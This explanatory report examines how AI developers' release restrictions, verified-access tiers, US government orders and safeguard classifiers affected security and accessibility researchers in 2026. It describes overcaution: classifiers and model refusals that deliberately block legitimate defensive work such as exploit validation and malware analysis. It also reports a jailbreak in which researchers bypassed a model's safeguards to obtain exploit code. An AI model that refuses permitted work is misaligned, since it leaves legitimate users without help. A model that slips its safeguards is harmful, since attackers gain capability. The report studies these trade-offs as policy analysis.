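# How restrictions on AI models affect security, accessibility and defensive researchers

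## Release restrictions and the researchers they affect

A release restriction is any limit that an AI developer or a government sets on who may use a model or what the model will do for them. Developers have set such limits since at least 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it worried about disinformation. Louise Marie Hurel recounts that episode in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

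In 2026 the worry shifted to hacking. In April Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public, saying it was too good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by Bruce Schneier and David Lie in Schneier on Security, reports that about 50 organisations got access, including Microsoft and Apple. In June the US government intervened in the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies now also run verified-access programmes, which relax the limits for security workers who prove who they are and what they do.

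These restrictions are aimed at attackers, but they also affect people who look for flaws to get them fixed, people who defend computer systems, and people who study disabled users' experiences with AI.

### Dual use

In security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program or file that takes advantage of one. Suppose a photo viewer crashes whenever it opens a certain malformed picture. The crash may be harmless, or it may let whoever made the picture take over the computer. The surest way to find out is to write an exploit, such as a picture that makes the viewer open the calculator. If the calculator opens, the viewer's makers can hardly dispute that the vulnerability is real. Once an engineer has written a fix, she opens the picture again to check that the calculator no longer appears.

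An attacker wants the same picture, but with something more harmful in place of the calculator. Dual use means that one request or capability serves both attack and defence.

In December 2025, attackers used a published demonstration exploit for React2Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used web technology, to target more than 50 organisations within hours. SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* describes this attack but still favours publishing such code.

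AI developers can seldom tell what a request is for from its wording alone. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to patch it or from a thief who has copied someone else's code. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that safety systems lack the real-world context needed to tell the two apart. They therefore make some arbitrary choices, refusing legitimate requests and letting harmful ones through.

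Release restrictions mattered little while models were poor at writing exploits. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, describes how quickly they improved in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the model produced working exploits 181 times in several hundred attempts. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed two. The position paper *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need AI agents with offensive skills of their own, because AI lets attackers work at a scale that human defenders cannot match. The Firefox results could also be read as a reason to restrict access to the capability.

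### Research on a model and research with a model

The term "AI security research" covers two quite different activities. Research on a model tests the model itself. A researcher might look for wording that gets it to ignore its safeguards (a jailbreak), or measure how much help it would give a criminal. Research with a model uses the model as a tool to test something else, such as a hospital's network or open-source software.

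Someone testing a model may want access before release, or with its safeguards off, because they are studying its bad behaviour. Someone using it to defend a hospital mostly wants it to answer their requests. RUSI treats outside evaluators and cybersecurity defenders as separate communities, and adds governments, which want to inspect models for their own purposes. RUSI (2026), a longer paper on secure access for outside evaluators, covers only companies and independent researchers who test closed models. Its conclusions do not necessarily apply to a defender who wants help with malware.

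Still, problems found in a model can affect the people who use it for defence. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, at least partly because of a report that users could get round their guardrails, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. Defenders lost the use of the models as a result.

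### Who the researchers are

Security testers attack systems with permission. Some work for penetration-testing firms or for a company's in-house "red team". Others are bug hunters, who look for flaws independently and often earn part of their income from bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

Defenders include incident responders and maintainers of open-source software. Incident responders investigate break-ins, which often means taking the attacker's malware apart. Maintainers, who are frequently unpaid, have to judge whether each reported flaw is real. Because defenders ask models about attackers' work, their questions can look a lot like an attacker's.

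Accessibility researchers study whether and how disabled people can use a technology, and many are disabled themselves. Most of their work does not involve hacking, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists it among the purposes of its verified-access programme. Restrictions still affect them, because nobody outside the developer can check whether a blind person's screen reader works with an unreleased model, and when a model becomes unavailable to everyone, these researchers lose access too.

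In all three groups, access depends heavily on who employs the researcher. An independent researcher works without the backing of the developer, a government or a large security company. A tester at a big software vendor may already have access through the employer, and if not, an administrator can apply using the company's certificates and annual report. Independent researchers apply on their own, and in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* only the lowest of three tiers is open to individuals.

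Schneier and Lie write that models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel. Models do worse on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems, where good results depend more on the user's expertise. Schneier and Lie therefore want academics and specialists in those fields to have access, since an attacker with the same expertise could use the model just as well.

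### Six points at which the work can stop

A researcher who wants a model's help can come to a halt at any of these points:

1. The developer has not released the model.
2. The model goes only to chosen organisations.
3. A classifier, or the model itself, blocks the request.
4. An application for verified access fails.
5. The developer withdraws the access or closes the account.
6. Location or nationality rules the person out.

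Joana, a hypothetical freelance bug hunter in Porto, has found a crash in an open-source library that hospitals use to display scans. She needs a working exploit to show that the crash matters.

Joana would like to use the strongest model there is, but she can't. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until it could improve the programs that detect misuse (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", but their job is to research the model, which doesn't include work on Joana's library.

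The next level of restriction is to release a model outside the company, but only to a list of organisations. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a "small group of trusted partners" approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI said at the time that such a process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic has since widened access, and in August it set out plans to admit more defenders in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026). As an individual, Joana would have had to wait for access in April or June.

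So she turns to a model that anyone can use. It goes through the library's code with her, and the crash does look dangerous. Then she asks for the exploit, and the exchange stops. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide distinguishes two ways this can happen. Either the surrounding system blocks, slows or reroutes the request, or the model replies but declines to help, which is called a model refusal. A system-level block typically comes from a safeguard classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and stops those it scores as dangerous. Under the guidance in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* in October 2026, everyone could use its ordinary models to review code and find vulnerabilities in their own source code, but classifiers might interrupt malware analysis or exploit validation, and Joana is more or less doing the latter.

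A researcher who applies for verified access may be refused without learning why. One individual applicant to OpenAI's programme wrote on the company's forum that they had passed the identity check but their application had still failed, and that support staff had no way to find out what was wrong (*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*). Anthropic's programme accepted the same person instantly, so a refusal from one company may be weak evidence about the applicant.

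Joana may not get her exploit even if her application succeeds. Anthropic puts "vulnerability triage and validation" in the tier that individuals can join and "exploit development" in the next tier up, which is open only to organisations. An exploit written to validate a vulnerability could fall under either. At OpenAI, individuals can apply for the Blue tier of the programme, now called Daybreak, but not for the more permissive Red tier. The Blue tier leaves the standard safeguards in place on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

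Even if Joana gets the access she needs, she can lose it. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Researchers can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI removed some people from the Blue tier after a technical error in its own verification process, then apologised and invited them to reapply with no guarantee of success. Joana would keep her ordinary account after this kind of withdrawal, but if a developer closes the account altogether, she loses the public model as well.

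A researcher's access can also depend on her nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Fable 5, the version for general use, had been out for three days. RUSI explains that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, to avoid problems in complying. Two weeks later Fable was still unavailable. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, complained of a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research", and that dozens of security leaders warned that the government might be weakening the country's defences. Anthropic has since brought both model lines back.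 A researcher's location can also limit her access without any government order, because OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

Few real people will face all six obstacles, and they do not all affect the same people. Most staff of large firms cannot use an unreleased model either, and the June order cut off everybody. Lists of chosen organisations and tiers closed to individuals mainly affect people like Joana.

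She can avoid nearly all of these restrictions by using an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download and run on their own machines. No company can then withdraw it or ask for her passport, although the model may still refuse some requests because of how its makers trained it. In mid-2026 RUSI judged that some open-weight models were closing in on the best closed ones in cybersecurity tests, but that closed models still had an advantage in the deepest reasoning about exploits. Schneier and Lie note that the security company Aisle had already reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Attackers can download these models too, which weakens the case for restricting closed models to the extent that open ones have caught up.

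### What is in dispute

The developers restrict models that can write working exploits because such models give a rare skill to anyone who can type a request, and the developers cannot tell from a request who sent it. They hope that giving defenders access first will get important software patched before attackers gain the same capability.

Critics object that attackers have other tools and ignore the rules, so the restrictions most affect the people who ask permission. Fifty companies, however well chosen, also cannot replace the expertise spread across the research community.

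OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have "created friction for good-faith work", and Anthropic warns even its approved users to expect some blocks on work that its rules allow. Neither company gives a rate in those statements for false positives, which are legitimate requests that a system treats as malicious. Such a rate would be hard to produce because the developer can count the requests it blocked but often cannot tell which were legitimate. Joana knows that her request was legitimate, but she sees only her own refusals. Researchers who hear about the restrictions and never apply do not appear in anyone's records, which makes it harder to estimate how much legitimate research the restrictions prevent.

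## How developers and governments choose who gets a restricted model

When Anthropic or OpenAI withholds a model from the public, it usually still lets some people outside the company use it. In 2026, the two developers chose many of these users by admitting the companies and public bodies they worked for. In June, the US government also took part in deciding who got access. Nearly all of this access was for research that used a model as a tool, rather than research into the model itself.

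### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network equipment maker Cisco, the chip maker Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but the announcement does not name them. Members could use the model on their own code and on open-source code.

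Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, enough to cover much of the members' work during the preview. It also gave $4 million to open-source security: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Open-source maintainers who wanted to use the model could apply through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source.

The announcement describes the kind of organisation Anthropic wanted but gives no threshold that an outside company could measure itself against. Anthropic came closer to giving one on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a successful attack on any partner's code "could be catastrophic", and that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements,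 which Anthropic did not specify.

That criterion is rough, and a company left off the list still can't tell whether it was too small, not secure enough, or never considered. The criterion also favours widely used software. The June group added power, water and healthcare, but many of the specialist systems that Schneier and Lie worried about, such as regional banking software, will never reach 100 million people.

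In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into Specialized Access, the middle tier of its Cyber Verification Program. Security teams can apply for that tier, so organisations no longer have to wait for Anthropic to pick them.

### What Mythos Preview found

The best argument for holding Mythos Preview back is the number of serious flaws it found while attackers did not have it. Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

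Anthropic itself ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects. The results went through several stages:

- The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws.
- It rated 6,202 of them as high or critical.
- Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202.
- They found that 1,587 of the 1,752 (90.6%) were real.
- They confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

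The 90.6% applies only to the 1,752 suspected flaws that somebody checked, all of which the model had rated as serious, so it can't be extended to the 23,019. The model also overestimated the severity of about three in ten of the real flaws. Still, 90.6% is a very good hit rate for a machine reading unfamiliar code.

If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, an attacker could have run the same search on the same public code. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed bugs. Anthropic expected many more patches, since its disclosure policy allows 90 days, and it thought maintainers had quietly fixed some bugs without its knowledge. But an attacker with the model in those weeks would have had hundreds of serious, unpatched bugs to choose from.

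The same numbers give less support to the idea that a short list of members is enough. Finding bugs had become easy, but there were too few people to check and fix them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Joana, the freelance bug hunter, could help if she confirmed a flaw and drafted the patch, though a thousand bug hunters with Mythos might well send maintainers more reports than patches. Because Anthropic scanned the open-source projects itself, those results can't show whether it chose the right partners.

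Simon Willison, an independent developer outside the programme, supported the restriction. He looked up one of Anthropic's examples, a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and found the public patch and the old code around it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, written on launch day, Willison (2026) called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

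### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI gave individuals access earlier. In April 2026, TestingCatalog reported that the company was expanding its verified-access programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Its main offering was GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had adjusted to refuse fewer security tasks. It could help analysts reverse-engineer compiled programs without the source code.

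*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, which OpenAI published on 16 April 2026, lists 17 organisations that had signed up. Eight are banks or investment firms, and five had also been launch partners in Glasswing. Smaller specialist firms, including Trail of Bits and Semgrep, received part of a $10 million credit fund. OpenAI also gave the model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

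OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June for "trusted defenders" whose work needed it. It advised most defenders to start with the ordinary GPT-5.5 under verified access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the successor released in August, was available only through Daybreak's Red tier.

Researchers in the Blue tier get far less help with advanced requests than those in the Red tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of such requests, which included building a chain of exploits and bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 2.0% for Blue users and 1.5% for everyone else, so Blue verification made almost no difference for this kind of work. Because OpenAI chose requests of the kind Red exists for, the test provides little evidence about malware analysis or incident response,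 where Blue removes a layer of blocking.

The gap was mostly in which requests the models refused. OpenAI also compared the two models on four tests of skill, and Sol did better on two of them: writing up vulnerabilities, and turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit under the standard limits. A Blue user already had a model that was about as capable but refused to do the work.

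In September, OpenAI released Astra widely but restricted some of what it could do. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits without a person guiding each step. At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use Astra for advanced security work, and Blue users were to get access later.

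An OpenAI spokesperson described the testers as people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, including the US government, but the company would not name them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). OpenAI accepted that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from making legitimate repairs (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

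On 5 November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a security version of Astra. It wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for Sol. Red customers have passed OpenAI's strictest checks, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model to only a select group of them at first and promised the rest access later.

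### Using a model through a vendor

Most hospitals, water companies and small banks will never join these lists of approved users. To reach them, OpenAI launched a partner programme on 22 June with *Daybreak* (2026). Security companies such as CrowdStrike, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks build OpenAI's models into their products, so their customers benefit without applying for access. The access stays with the partner, and when OpenAI let partners use its Red models too in August, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) repeated that access "is not transferred directly to the customer".

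OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two ways customers get the model's work. Some buy a product that uses the model to perform set tasks and shows them selected results. Others buy a service in which the vendor's staff operate the model and report what they find.

Suppose a small hospital pays for Sophos Managed Risk, which uses OpenAI's models to work out whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the hospital's network. After a Sophos analyst reviews the results, the hospital's IT manager gets a verdict, the evidence for it and advice on how to fix the flaw. If she has no security staff, this is probably more useful to her than the model alone.

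With direct access, she could give the model the code for an old X-ray system, ask for an exploit, tell it why the first attempt failed, and try again. Through a vendor, she can use the model only for tasks the vendor has set up. If those don't cover the X-ray system, she has to persuade the vendor's staff to look at it.

The programme does even less for Joana, who wants to test other people's software rather than protect her own network. It doesn't help with research on the model either. An accessibility researcher could check whether a blind analyst can use the Sophos product with a screen reader, but would learn nothing about OpenAI's own interface.

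In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) also promised smaller defenders $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months. Water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers get priority.

Another scheme, Patch the Planet, pays expert researchers to use the models on behalf of open-source maintainers. The researchers check each finding and prepare the fix before a maintainer sees it. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, by autumn the scheme covered 65 projects and had produced 1,885 findings and 661 patches, 458 of which maintainers had accepted. These figures aren't comparable with Glasswing's early ones, because the periods differ and OpenAI doesn't report severe flaws separately. But the scheme does provide people to check findings and fix flaws, which is where Anthropic found the shortage.

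### The US government's restrictions in June 2026

At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials were still designing the system on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

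The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern behind its order, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them completed it.

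Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order.

Its legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter relied on two provisions:

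- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China. The order covered foreigners from everywhere.
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Neither provision settles whether using a model over the internet is an export. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the rule requires a release of the technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code.

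Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because engineers can sometimes work back from a compiled program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat sharing the compiled program as a deemed export. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order.

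On paper, the order shut out people who were neither US citizens nor lawful residents, and organisations not incorporated in the United States. That presumably included the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. In practice it shut out every customer, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company gives the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

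| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations that the government had approved |
| 1 July | The public | The approved US organisations, with other Glasswing partners still waiting |

The partial lifting on 26 June changed the basis of selection from nationality, which had officially been the test for two weeks, to employer. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the new letter, which allowed Anthropic to serve the organisations on an attached list and "their foreign national employees". A Portuguese engineer at a listed company could now use Mythos 5, but an American freelancer could not.

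The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that this was 18 days after the company had pulled it. The version defenders got back had a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

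On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the administration. It did so at the administration's request, without an export order. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that there were about 20 such customers and that OpenAI did not name them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained: "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic could at least cite a letter and a regulation, whereas a company that wanted Sol had no published rule to meet and no decision to appeal.

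OpenAI expected a broader release within weeks, and by 10 August Sol was in general use with the standard safeguards.

### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was pausing general release of new models. Models already public will stay public. The pause has no end date, and lifting it depends on better misuse filters.

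Anthropic had set much the same condition in April, when it said Mythos Preview's successors would need better safeguards before public release. Fable 5 came out nine weeks later, but this pause could be longer or shorter.

Amodei paused *general* release, so Anthropic could presumably still give a new model to selected organisations. If it does, people outside those organisations will fall further behind until the pause ends.

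### Who got in at each stage

Anthropic and OpenAI now help decide which security firms get the best tools, and they also make money from those tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Success in the security business used to depend mostly on talent, data and infrastructure, but it now also depends on access to models.

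The published lists partly support this complaint. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing, appeared on OpenAI's April list, and joined its partner programme in June. Competitors such as SentinelOne and Check Point did not appear on a published list until June, eleven weeks after Glasswing began, though some of them may have been among Glasswing's unnamed members. The lists also don't show that early access won anyone customers, a possibility Axios said to watch for.

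The developers reply that they are widening access in stages, as their safeguards improve. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks, and by September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. Access went first to technology giants and Wall Street banks, then to power and water companies, and later to local governments and community banks.

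The reply is therefore mostly true for any one model. But developers keep releasing stronger models, and each time most people have to wait for access again. In September OpenAI had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, but it opened Astra's advanced security features to only a handful of testers and told Blue users they would get them later. Whatever access Blue users gained on Astra doesn't carry over to the newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, where the standard safeguards still apply to them. A bug hunter who is always one model behind may mostly find flaws that someone with earlier access has already reported.

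Widening access in stages has also worked better for organisations with something important to protect than for people skilled at finding flaws in other people's software. Glasswing admitted organisations, and the subsidies go mainly to those that run essential services. Joana has to rely on the programmes for individuals, which don't offer the strongest tools.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the choices were fair, because they mostly can't see who was chosen. Anthropic's launch announcement named eleven of Glasswing's first 50 or so members, and the June announcement named none of the 150 new members. OpenAI did not publish the names of Astra's testers or Sol's first customers.

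### Cryptographic findings withheld in December 2026

When a developer restricts a model, the public usually still learns what flaws it found, because the details come out after maintainers patch them. This let Willison check the OpenBSD example without using Mythos.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they named no algorithms and said they were withholding their methods. They had told the US government first. Independent cryptographers therefore don't have access to the models or the results.

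The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. A hospital's security engineer can respond by moving to those standards, but she can't tell which of her systems to move first because she doesn't know which algorithms are weak. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed, after a briefing from the US, that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*), but the engineer can't check this herself.

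Five days earlier, Anthropic had handled other cryptographic results differently, publishing four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. One of the papers described a new attack. A panel of cryptographers read the work and concluded, in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, that the attack does not break the US standards, though they expect it to improve. Because they had the papers, they could assess the attack without access to the model.

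Algorithms already in use warrant more care because a weak one may be in millions of products from thousands of companies, and replacing it can take years. By contrast, a browser's maintainer can issue a patch for a flaw. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also favours careful disclosure, but in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she argues against slowing the research itself. Two companies have already made such discoveries separately, and she argues that nobody can assume they will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

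## How automated safeguards block defensive work

Most researchers outside the developers' programmes use public models, where software checks security requests before or during the model's answer. These checks block some legitimate work, but it is hard to say how much. The most detailed study tested models from 2024, and the developers' newer tests don't show how often the checks block practising defenders. Nearly all the evidence is about research that uses a model, such as taking malware apart, rather than research that tests the model itself.

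### What happens to a request

Suppose Joana asks Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public in September 2026, to turn her crash into an exploit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes two checks. A small program called a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. If an exchange seems related to cybersecurity, the probe passes it to a safeguard classifier, which is itself a language model. The system uses both results to determine whether to block the exchange.

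If the request gets through, the model usually answers it, though a model refusal is still possible.

If the checks block the request, most of Anthropic's products pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired so consistently during Anthropic's hacking tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Joana may not get her exploit from the older model either, because it has its own classifiers. Anthropic's guidance from July lists exploitation among the activities that these classifiers block by default.

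OpenAI has also rerouted risky-looking requests, sending them from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to *Cyber Safety*, its guide to the coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes other obstacles that customers can meet when they connect their own software to its models. If they have an agreement that OpenAI won't store their data, a check on each request can cut off an answer partway through.

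Any of these customers can also lose access to the model for up to seven days after enough suspicious activity. If a company doesn't give each user a separate identifier, the suspension may cover the whole organisation. An incident responder who asks about ransomware all morning could therefore cause colleagues who never asked about it to lose access.

A user can trigger the checks without typing anything suspicious. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in Anthropic's Opus 5, released in July, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and the output of connected tools. An analyst could trigger them by asking for a summary of a server log that contains an attacker's commands.

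### Why stopping more attackers stops more defenders

A classifier in effect scores each exchange by how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. If Joana and a thief send the same words about the same file, they get the same score, so no threshold can block only the thief. Even when defenders and attackers send different requests, their scores overlap because defenders also ask about attacks.

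In a hypothetical case, a developer receives 100,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers. At one threshold, its classifier blocks 90 of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones, or about 1,000. Lowering the threshold to block 99 malicious requests raises the false-positive rate to 5%, or about 5,000 legitimate requests. The change stops nine more malicious requests but also blocks about 4,000 more legitimate ones. It could still be worthwhile if one of those nine would have helped an attacker shut down a hospital.

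Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers' threshold low enough to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this zone the "safety margin". The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because wording that barely gets past the classifier will probably unlock something harmless. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

The safeguards made Fable 5 hard to misuse. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, one that removes all the safeguards, according to The Hacker News (2026). But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These results don't cover attackers who use a different model.

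Developers can also improve the trade-off by building a better classifier or by changing what it is supposed to block. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* predicted that Opus 5's classifiers would intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. In Anthropic's tests, they still caught nearly as many harmful requests. Part of the improvement came from a policy change that let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities.

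Opus 5 was also much worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, so an attacker the safeguards missed would gain less from it. When Anthropic released the more capable Fable 5.1 in September, it returned to a wider safety margin. Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch but more than Opus 5 does, so defenders who choose the strongest public model also have more of their harmless requests blocked.

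### Which tasks the developers block

In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to recognise:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing or debugging malware, ransomware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, bug bounties | Block |
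| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, reading logs, incident response, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

All of Joana's work is for bug bounties, which fall in a category that Anthropic intends to block. Some prohibited techniques also have defensive uses. For example, Anthropic admits that defenders regularly practise evading detection, but it blocks help with this because attackers gain far more from it.

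Classifiers may also block incident responders from doing work that Anthropic considers benign. In July, the benign category included reverse-engineering malware, but Anthropic warned in its October guidance that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. Both statements can be true if malware analysis often falls inside the safety margin.

Finding vulnerabilities is now easier for people who have the source code. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 let everyone look for flaws in source code but block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic reasons that attackers more often lack the source code, but many independent researchers lack it too. Someone who wants to test a hospital's infusion pump may have only the compiled program, because the manufacturer keeps the code secret.

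Anthropic lets verified users do some of these tasks. Its lowest tier covers malware analysis, the next covers penetration testing, and the highest covers tests of critical infrastructure. In July, the company said that ordinary applications could not unlock prohibited uses.

OpenAI publishes less detail about what it blocks. Its Codex guide lists penetration testing, vulnerability research, large-scale scanning, malware analysis and threat intelligence as dual-use work. OpenAI removes the system-level checks for Daybreak's Blue tier, but the model may still refuse some requests, such as one to run a penetration test on a live system.

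Because of those refusals, Blue users did barely better than the public in OpenAI's test of advanced requests. Special training helped more, but even GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the requests, well below its successor's rate.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a Mac program that gets round password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused and GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. A penetration tester might need such a program, but so might someone stealing people's logins, and it's hard to call a refusal to the general public a mistake.

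### The *Defensive Refusal Bias* study

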